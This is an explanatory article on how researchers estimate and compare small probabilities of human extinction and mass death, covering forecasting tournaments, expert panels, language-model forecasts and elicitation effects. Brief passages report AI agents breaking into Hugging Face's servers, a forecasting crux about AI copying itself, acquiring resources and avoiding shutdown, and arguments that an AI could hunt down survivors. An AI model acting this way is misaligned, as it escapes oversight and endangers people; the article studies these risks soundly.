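# Expected-value reasoning about small risks of human extinction and mass death

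## What the two figures measure

Researchers who study global risks estimate the probability of human extinction and of an event that kills a large share of humanity. They mainly consider nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI) as causes. A typical pair of estimates might be a 0.3 percent chance that humanity dies out by 2050 and a 5.4 percent chance that some event kills at least a tenth of all people by then. Someone who has to use these estimates to spend money or pass laws will want to know whether to worry more about extinction or the smaller but far likelier disaster, and how far to trust each number.

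Both numbers are sample values. No published forecast seems to give exactly this pair, though several come close. The most likely source would be the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which four leading language models estimate the chance of various disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that collects and studies forecasts, launched it in September 2026. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the models' median estimates on 10 September as 8.5 percent for an event of any cause that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, and 6 percent for one that AI causes. The launch figures include no estimate for extinction. The models run again every week (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026), and their estimates change. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reported a little later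 that the AI figure for 2050 was below 5 percent. That figure may have been 5.4 percent at some point in between, but it would still cover only AI.

The 0.3 percent figure has a firmer match in a forecasting tournament the institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who were picked for their record of accurate short-range forecasts. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2050 from all causes was 0.3 percent. Their median for the death of a tenth of humanity was 3.85 percent, so the tournament matches only one of the two figures. The institute's AIRO announcement also contains a 0.3 percent figure, but that is a panel of experts' estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030.

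### Terms

Extinction is the death of all humans. Mass death here means an event that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years, or about 820 million of today's roughly 8.2 billion people. Many studies call this a global catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. This could include a permanent tyranny, even with billions of people still alive. Mass death is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuild.

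A credence is a probability that states how strongly a person believes something, whether or not it is based on an observed frequency. When a life insurer gives a client a 0.3 percent chance of dying this year, it bases that number on how many similar clients have died. No such count exists for human extinction. A forecaster whose credence in extinction by 2050 is 0.3 percent considers it about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 3 red balls and 997 white ones.

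Expected value is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. A lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of 500 dollars has an expected value of 5 dollars, although it never pays 5 dollars. Risk analysts do the same multiplication with harms. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* gives the risk from a threat as its probability times its expected severity. Some of the studies it covers concern extinction, others concern the collapse of civilisation or a global catastrophe, and some specify no severity, so their probabilities alone are not enough to rank the threats.

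### Thresholds

A forecasting question needs a clear threshold, and organisers set very different ones. The 2022 tournament had one threshold for extinction and another for catastrophe. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asked about "near extinction", which *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) defines in a summary of the site's forecasts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents a survey of 272 experts about "catastrophic" outcomes, a term that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* defines.

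| Source | Outcome | What has to happen | Survivors, out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Under 5,000 |
| *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* | Near extinction | Population falls by at least 10% within 5 years and at least 95% within 25 | Up to 410 million |
| Hadshar | Catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within 5 years | Up to 7.4 billion |
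| IDM | Catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | Possibly everyone |

If 95 percent of people died, 410 million would remain, which is more than the present population of the United States and some 80,000 times the tournament's cutoff. A forecast of near extinction therefore covers many futures in which humanity survives, and it can serve as little more than a rough ceiling for the chance of extinction over the same period.

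Differing definitions of "catastrophe" are a bigger problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, while the other group gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3 percent chance. The MIT threshold of a million deaths is about an eight-hundredth of the death toll that the 0.3 percent refers to, and a single severe hurricane can reach its alternative threshold of 100 billion dollars in damage. The thirtyfold gap between the estimates therefore can't show whether the two groups disagree.

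The "10 percent" threshold has more than one meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports on the institute's standing panel of AI experts, counts a catastrophe when more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Roughly 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so on a literal reading ordinary deaths would supply nearly 4 of those 10 points. Metaculus asked instead about a 10 percent fall in population, which births offset. With some 130 million births a year, about 1.5 billion people would have to die in five years to shrink the population by a tenth, though births would surely drop after a disaster of this size, which would lower that number. Few forecasters probably calculate this precisely, but the two thresholds differ by hundreds of millions of deaths and usually go by the same name.

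Estimates of existential catastrophe raise the same difficulty. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of one at about one in six by 2120, while the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1 percent by 2100. Hadshar warns against comparing the two directly, since Ord's category is broader and his date is later. Some of the gap must be disagreement about the world, but nobody can work out how much from the two totals.

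### Nesting

Extinction by 2050 is also mass death by 2050. To get from 8.2 billion people to fewer than 5,000 in 24 years, humanity would have to lose far more than a tenth of its members in some five-year stretch. So unless the question excludes extinction, the 5.4 percent already contains the 0.3 percent, and the chance of mass death with survivors is

5.4% − 0.3% = 5.1%.

Adding the two figures to get 5.7 percent would count extinction twice, unless the forecaster meant 5.4 percent to cover only mass death with survivors. Subtracting the extinction figure from the mass-death figure is exact for one person with consistent probabilities, but approximate for group medians, because the person with the median estimate for extinction is often not the person with the median estimate for mass death.

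Nesting also gives a way to break the extinction figure into parts:

P(extinction) = P(mass death) × P(extinction, given mass death).

With the sample values, the last term is 0.3 / 5.4, or about 1 in 18. A forecaster who accepts both figures must therefore believe that a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity has about a 1 in 18 chance of causing extinction. People who find 0.3 percent impossible to judge may still have an opinion about this conditional probability.

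Metaculus uses the same breakdown for each cause and adds up the results, which slightly overstates the total because it treats the causes as mutually exclusive. The ratio of near-extinction risk to catastrophe risk varies enormously between causes. In the September 2023 forecasts that *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists, nuclear war had a 2.86 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.06 percent chance of causing near extinction, a ratio of about 1 in 48. For AI the figures were 6.16 and 3.39 percent, a ratio of more than 1 in 2. An overall ratio of 1 in 18 is therefore an average over very different dangers, and it would change if the mix of dangers changed, even if the total chance of mass death stayed the same.

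With the overlap removed, expected deaths can be compared using severity, s, the share of the population that an event kills. Extinction has s = 1 and contributes 0.003 × 8.2 billion, or about 25 million expected deaths. Mass death with survivors contributes 0.051 × s × 8.2 billion, which is about 42 million at the lowest severity the definition allows, s = 0.1. The two contributions would be equal at s = 0.059, which is too small to count as mass death. So on these figures mass death with survivors always accounts for more expected deaths than extinction does. Extinction can be the greater concern only if it destroys something beyond the lives of the people who die in it, such as the lives of everyone who would have come after them, and whether to count that is a moral question.

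### Horizons

A probability of this kind means little without its horizon, the period it covers. To compare forecasts with different horizons, analysts often convert them into an annual risk, on the assumption that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is h, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. The chance P that the event happens at least once in T years is whatever remains:

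P = 1 − (1 − h)^T, and therefore h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) uses this formula to convert the tournament's extinction forecasts to 2100 into annual risks. Over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, a 5.4 percent risk is about 0.23 percent a year, and a 0.3 percent risk is about 0.0125 percent a year. Dividing P by T gives nearly the same answers here, but it gives too low a figure when P is large. A 50 percent risk over 24 years is 2.8 percent a year, while division gives 2.1 percent.

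The formula can also convert an annual rate into the risk over a longer period. At 0.23 percent a year, the chance of mass death over a century is about 21 percent. The chance of extinction, at its own annual rate, is about 1.2 percent. "21 percent this century" would sound far more alarming than "5.4 percent by 2050", but they are the same forecast if the annual risk is constant. The annual rate also depends on the forecast's starting date. The tournament's superforecasters gave 0.3 percent for extinction by 2050, looking 28 years ahead, so their annual rate was 0.0107 percent, a little lower than the sample value's.

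Constant risk is a convenient assumption that forecasters often reject. The AIRO models gave a 0.04 percent chance of mass death from any cause within twelve months. At a constant rate, that would add up to about 1 percent by the end of 2050, but the models forecast 8.5 percent. Their forecasts imply a risk of nearly 0.4 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. They forecast 19 percent by 2100, which implies about 0.24 percent a year between 2050 and 2100. An annual figure derived from a 2050 forecast is useful for comparing that forecast with others, but it is a poor estimate of next year's risk.

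### The dispute of September 2026

Numbers like these circulated mostly among specialists until September 2026. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put its audience at over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon publicly and put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". Explanations of why this caught on when similar statements had not are guesses. Harford suspects the timing, since AI agents had recently broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios adds that people inside a laboratory can say 10 percent to mean that they are extremely uncertain, while outsiders hear a warning of a risk they would never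 accept from an aircraft maker. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable", and then that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reissued because of the uproar, goes further and argues that governments should not base policy on such estimates.

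Hubinger's 10 percent estimate covered ten years. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) changed the period to "by 2030", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted his post correctly but made the same change a few lines later. The slip more than doubled the implied annual risk, from about 1.05 percent to about 2.4 percent if the period runs to the end of 2030.

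Some reports also changed the outcome being described to extinction. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly"; the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of AIRO describes this as a 25 percent chance of human extinction. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which Chivers (2026) quoted under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano had also written that "most people could die" if humans lose control of a superintelligence, which describes mass death.

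## Estimates from expert panels, forecasting tournaments and language models

Human extinction has never happened, so most published estimates of its probability come from elicitation, which means asking people, and lately language models, how likely it is. Researchers have to choose the respondents, word the question, decide whether respondents may discuss it and whether to pay them for good answers, and then combine the answers into one number. Any of these decisions can change the result, and the wording alone has changed it by a factor of several hundred thousand.

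### Surveys

The cheapest method is to email a questionnaire to many experts. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers this way since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the group's fourth survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in a leading AI journal or at one of five leading conferences in 2023. About 10 percent answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Their median answer was a 10 percent chance that future AI progress causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3 percent.

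Nobody knows what the other 90 percent think. People who worry about AI may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, which would raise the figures. AI Impacts also suspects that it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew on, but it isn't clear whether this would raise or lower the figures. The question also covers much more than extinction and gives no end date, so a 10 percent answer is compatible with a very small chance of extinction by 2050.

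The median doubled from 5 percent in the 2023 survey to 10 percent in 2024, though opinion may not have shifted much. Portfolio reports that 51 percent of respondents, across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used in 2024, answered 10 percent or more. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so if 2 percent of the respondents had written 5 instead of 10, the median could have been around 5 percent again.

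The survey also shows how much wording can affect answers. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was instead about the date by which machines could do every occupation, the answer was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it's hard to see why the second date should be 56 years later, and the researchers don't claim to know. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar problem in the first survey of the series. Some respondents gave the year by which an event would have a set chance of happening, such as 50 percent. Others gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years, such as 25. A consistent person's answers to both would lie on the same curve of probability over time, but the two formats produced different curves for every forecasting question in the survey,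 and the researchers averaged them.

### The Delphi method

Unlike survey respondents, experts in a Delphi study rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and then rate it again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. In one Delphi study, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. The experts came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). According to IDM, they went through three rounds in late 2025 and spread their probability for each risk over five levels of severity. Their figures assumed business as usual. When they assumed cost-effective countermeasures instead, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

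Their threshold for catastrophe was far below mass death, but the figures are still high. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists 21.5 percent for AI that acquires dangerous capabilities, 21 percent for cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons, 18 percent for concentration of power, 16.6 percent for an AI arms race and 12.8 percent for false information. These can't simply be added, since an arms race might well lead to the weapons. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 63 percent if the five risks were independent, and 21.5 percent if they overlapped as much as possible. The study's separate estimates are consistent with any figure in that range, so they don't provide a single figure for AI.

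### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. It gave its 169 participants financial incentives and months to argue with each other. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general.

The tournament's organisers advertised for participants with *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which invited anyone interested to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* later found details about the participants in the 754 pages of full results. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated extinction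 as one of the world's most important problems. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and therefore more inclined to believe in extinction. This is a guess, but the organisers did warn that the experts who signed up did not represent their fields.

Peter McCluskey was more worried about AI than most other superforecasters. In an account quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, he complained that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. "Expert" in the results below therefore means someone with a respectable publication or job in one of the fields, not necessarily someone who builds AI systems.

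The tournament had four stages. Participants began with private forecasts, then joined teams on an online platform, where they explained their reasoning, read other people's and revised their forecasts. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

### Reciprocal scoring

It is easy enough to pay forecasters for persuasive arguments, but harder to pay them for accuracy when the question is whether humanity will be extinct in 2100. If it is, no one will be alive to receive the payment. If it isn't, forecasts of 0.4 percent and 3 percent will look about equally good, since both implied that humanity would probably survive.

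For questions that reached beyond 2030, the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring. According to Hadshar, each participant gave a probability for the event and then predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts would answer. The organisers compared these predictions with the actual answers, and the participants who came closest scored highest. A superforecaster who believed the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, but correctly predicted a median of 1 percent for the superforecasters and 6 percent for the experts, would have earned a top score whatever the true risk.

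*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) sets out the case for reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other people's judgments. Those predictions can be scored at once, while feedback on the accuracy of forecasts about existential risk comes far too slowly. The hope is that participants can predict the others well only by understanding their arguments. If everyone else is thinking carefully about the risk, the best way to predict their answers may be to think carefully about it too. But the method rewards participants for predicting a shared mistake just as much as for predicting a shared insight. Hadshar reports some evidence that good reciprocal scores go with accurate short-range forecasts, but none yet that they go with accurate forecasts over decades.

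The people who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports estimates of the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at predicting others' forecasts put it at 0.4 percent, and the worst fifth put it at 7 percent. Among experts, the best fifth put it at 1.1 percent and the worst fifth at 32 percent. The paper suggests that the best predictors gave lower estimates because they better understood their opponents' arguments.

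Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think roughly as they do. The superforecasters' median was 1 percent. Someone at 0.4 percent who assumed that the superforecasters agreed would have missed by 0.6 of a percentage point, while someone at 7 percent would have missed by 6 points. The more worried forecaster would have scored worse even if both had understood the arguments equally well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, did find that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Superforecasters also know each other and have spent years discussing forecasts together. Hadshar points out that they were better than the experts at predicting superforecasters but not at predicting experts.

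### What the participants forecast

This table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The last column divides the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure to show how often the group expected each kind of catastrophe to end in extinction.

| Cause and group | More than 10% of humans die within 5 years | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Implied chance that the catastrophe ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
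| Any cause, experts | 20% | 6% | 1 in 3 |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 1 in 9 |
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |

The superforecasters thought that nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten suggests, plausibly, that this is because people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, at least at first, and a pandemic might never reach some isolated groups, whereas an AI could hunt the survivors down. Participants who doubted this argued that millions of people live very remotely and that an AI would have little reason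 to go to the trouble of killing them. Most of the tournament's arguments about AI concerned whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would have a means and a motive to kill everyone, and whether people would hand it control of critical systems because it was so efficient.

The forecasts for pathogens deserve less weight than the others because participants didn't debate them. The tournament's funders worried that discussing engineered pandemics would spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers left the topic out of the main tournament and asked about it in a survey afterwards. The superforecasters considered nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Toby Ord ranked the two risks the other way round, giving engineered pandemics a 3.3 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and nuclear war 0.1 percent. According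 to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the experts' median forecast for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55 percent, which is higher than the superforecasters' forecast.

The superforecasters' extinction estimates for separate causes add up to only about half of their 1 percent estimate for extinction from any cause. AI, nuclear war and both kinds of pathogen come to about 0.47 percent, and asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes add only 0.0043 percent. Medians need not add up, and some participants may have had unnamed dangers in mind. The total also came from a separate question, and participants may have given a rounder and larger number for "any cause" than they would have reached by considering the causes one at a time. The catastrophe estimates fit together much better, with separate causes adding up to about 8 percent against a total of 9.05 percent.

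After the tournament, the organisers asked how these forecasts would change if human-level AI arrived by 2070. The median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 percent among experts. The superforecasters' original estimates were therefore low partly because they doubted that such AI would arrive soon, but their median was still well below the experts' when they assumed that it would.

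News stories often report one group's figure as the whole tournament's. IDM, for instance, gave the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as about 3 percent. That was the experts' estimate, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4 percent.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that the two groups would converge. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). In their first private forecasts, AI experts gave a 6 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.5 percent. By the end, the figures were 3 and 0.38 percent. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve.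 Karger doesn't put much weight even on this narrowing, because the experts might have been responding to the news at the time rather than to anyone's argument.

Practical problems probably caused some of the failure. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants recalled that feedback could take more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and that most of their dozen teammates were anonymous. There were 59 questions, and McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few points that divided people, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Karger remembered experts citing Ord's book and superforecasters replying that it was just one philosopher's opinion, after which neither side made any progress.

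Karger and colleagues propose a less charitable explanation. They argue that the failure to converge would be puzzling if the participants had been patiently weighing evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when there is little risk of being proved wrong. As evidence, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This also fits a sincere belief that AI progress will be gradual at first and then very fast. Karger himself told Rodriguez and Harris that the early part of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line.

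The participants agreed more about how to allocate money than about how large the risks were. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters apparently thought AI was a smaller danger than nuclear war but more neglected.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out whether better conditions would help. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing, arguing online and holding video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent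 31.

The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their estimates.

The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement. It found little support for the first, that people hadn't engaged or hadn't understood each other, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. It also found little support for the idea that the groups expected different things of the next few years. It asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI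 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their forecast from 0.1 to about 1 percent. But they gave it only about a 1 percent chance, so they expected their forecast to change little. Without such a finding, consistency would require them to lower it only to about 0.09 percent. For a typical pair of opponents, whose forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, the institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap by about 1.2 points.

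The two groups disagreed about the long run. Both were confident that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with the sceptics at 90 percent and the concerned group at 88 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, to a broad set of terrible outcomes from AI, which included extinction and a large fall in population and wellbeing. Even allowing for this broader definition, the rise in the sceptics' estimates from 0.12 percent by 2100 to 30 percent over a thousand years suggests that they mostly thought the danger was far away, rather than that AI was safe.

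The institute found that different starting points lay behind this. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Similarly, in the tournament, people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war. People probably have a general sense of how fragile the world is that partly shapes their forecasts for particular risks, since the evidence about such different dangers is unlikely to line up in this way by chance.

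### The expert panel in 2026

The tournament took place before ChatGPT existed. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to roughly the same people over three years. A change in the median is therefore less likely to come from a change in who answered than it would be with separate one-off surveys. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

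The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included questions about mass death. The median expert gave a 0.3 percent chance that AI would cause it by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. For mass death from any cause, the medians were 4.2 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. The 4.2 percent is not far from the sample value of 5.4, but it can't be paired with a forecast of extinction because the institute's account of the wave doesn't include one.

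The institute also asked experts to consider two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In one, progress is slow and AI is a capable assistant. In the other, progress is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The experts' answers are below, alongside the September forecasts of the language models in AIRO.

| Chance that AI causes mass death | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
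|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO language models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from slow to rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a consistent forecaster's overall figure, shown in the middle row, would be an average of the other two, weighted by the chance of each scenario. The medians imply that the chance of rapid progress is about 24 percent for 2030, 25 percent for 2050 and 38 percent for 2100. It should be the same each time, because the scenarios all concern progress up to 2030. The mismatch doesn't necessarily mean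 the experts contradicted themselves, since there may well be in-between scenarios and group medians don't have to obey this arithmetic. But it is a reason not to read much into the difference between, say, 5 and 4 percent.

Someone who imagines rapid AI progress may also imagine fierce competition and weak regulation, so the conditional figures don't show that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five. The experts did argue that speed itself matters, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

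The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of mass death this century to AI if AI progress was rapid, and about 30 percent if it was slow. Some panellists thought AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. The AI figure would then include many future wars and pandemics, and the tournament's division of risk by cause would be much less meaningful. Biology is the clearest example. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Whether deaths in such an epidemic are attributed to AI or to a pathogen depends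 on how the question defines a cause.

LEAP also had a question about much smaller harms, asking for the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent, so here the public was the least worried. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying that by their 62 percent gives roughly a 16 percent chance of one by then. The Delphi experts gave 21.5 percent by 2030 to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. Their higher death threshold should have made their figure lower than LEAP's. The two panels therefore disagree, unless most of the 21.5 percent stands for damage to democracy or privacy, which LEAP's question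 leaves out.

### Language models as forecasters

AIRO replaces the panel with four language models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO uses the eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, with only one from each model family. When AIRO launched in September 2026, the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model forecasts every event over several periods, the shortest lasting six months and the longest ending in 2100, and AIRO publishes the unweighted median of the four forecasts.

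Language models can answer hundreds of questions every week, and their forecasts can include news that came out after a panel was surveyed in May. They also make it easy to test assumptions. Each of the four models first forecast how high the best score on the capabilities index would be six months later. Each model's estimate of the probability of AI-caused mass death by 2030 rose, typically by a factor of 1.42, when it assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47 to about 0.67 percent.

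The panel had only four models, though. Their estimates of the probability of AI-caused mass death by 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6 percent. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two added up to 12, and since neither was above 7.5, neither was below 4.5. The median therefore doesn't show that three models were fairly close together and Opus 5 was far below them. AIRO would have published 5.25 percent if it had used the mean, and 1.5 percent, which is below the human experts' 2 percent, if it had used Opus 5 alone.

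By the time Harford wrote about the dashboard, the 2050 figure had fallen below 5 percent. Good news might have lowered the models' estimates, but a change in the panel could also have lowered the median, even if no model's estimate had changed. For example, if a newly released model with an estimate of 3 percent had replaced one of the two models with the highest estimates, the median would have fallen to between 3.75 and 4.5 percent.

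It's also doubtful how independent the models' forecasts are. Two of the four models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all were presumably trained on much the same text, including published forecasts by humans. Their estimate of the probability of AI-caused mass death by 2050 is three times the LEAP experts' figure. The difference could reflect something the experts missed, but it could equally reflect how much people have written about AI disasters, and we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

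### Percentages and odds

Alongside the tournament, the institute put the same questions to 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5 percent for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. This result is troubling for elicitation. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris he first thought the organisers might as well have asked random people on the internet.

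The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2), through dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime), to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

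The AI figure had fallen by a factor of 600,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction means 410 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 550. The same people had given both estimates, but someone using them to set a budget would treat extinction as the world's most urgent problem under the first and barely notice it under the second.

The second answers may be the considered ones, and the percentages may have been an artefact. Most people rarely see a percentage below 1 outside a bank, so someone who means "very unlikely" may well write 2 percent without intending 1 in 50. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15 percent.

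But the odds format has its own bias. Karger describes a follow-up in which the institute removed the least likely events from the list, and several respondents turned out to be choosing whatever the lowest probability on the list was. They seem to have meant that the outcome was as unlikely as anything listed, so their number depended on what the institute had included. The 1 in 30 million figure is also hard to take literally, since it would make extinction from AI this century a third as likely as a given baby becoming president. The superforecasters' figure for extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes alone, about 1 in 23,000, is some 650 times the public's second figure for all causes combined.

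The experiment also changed both the format and the list of examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested a test that would separate the two effects, in which some people see the same rare events as percentages and others see odds with only common events, such as a die landing on five.

The most important question about the 0.3 percent is whether superforecasters' and experts' answers would fall as the public's did. Karger said in 2024 that nobody had tested this. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker because superforecasters are used to small probabilities and most of the experts already had settled views. This seems likely, but the public's answers fell so far that even a much weaker effect would matter. If the superforecasters' answers fell by only a factor of 100,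 their 0.3 percent by 2050 would become 1 in 33,000.

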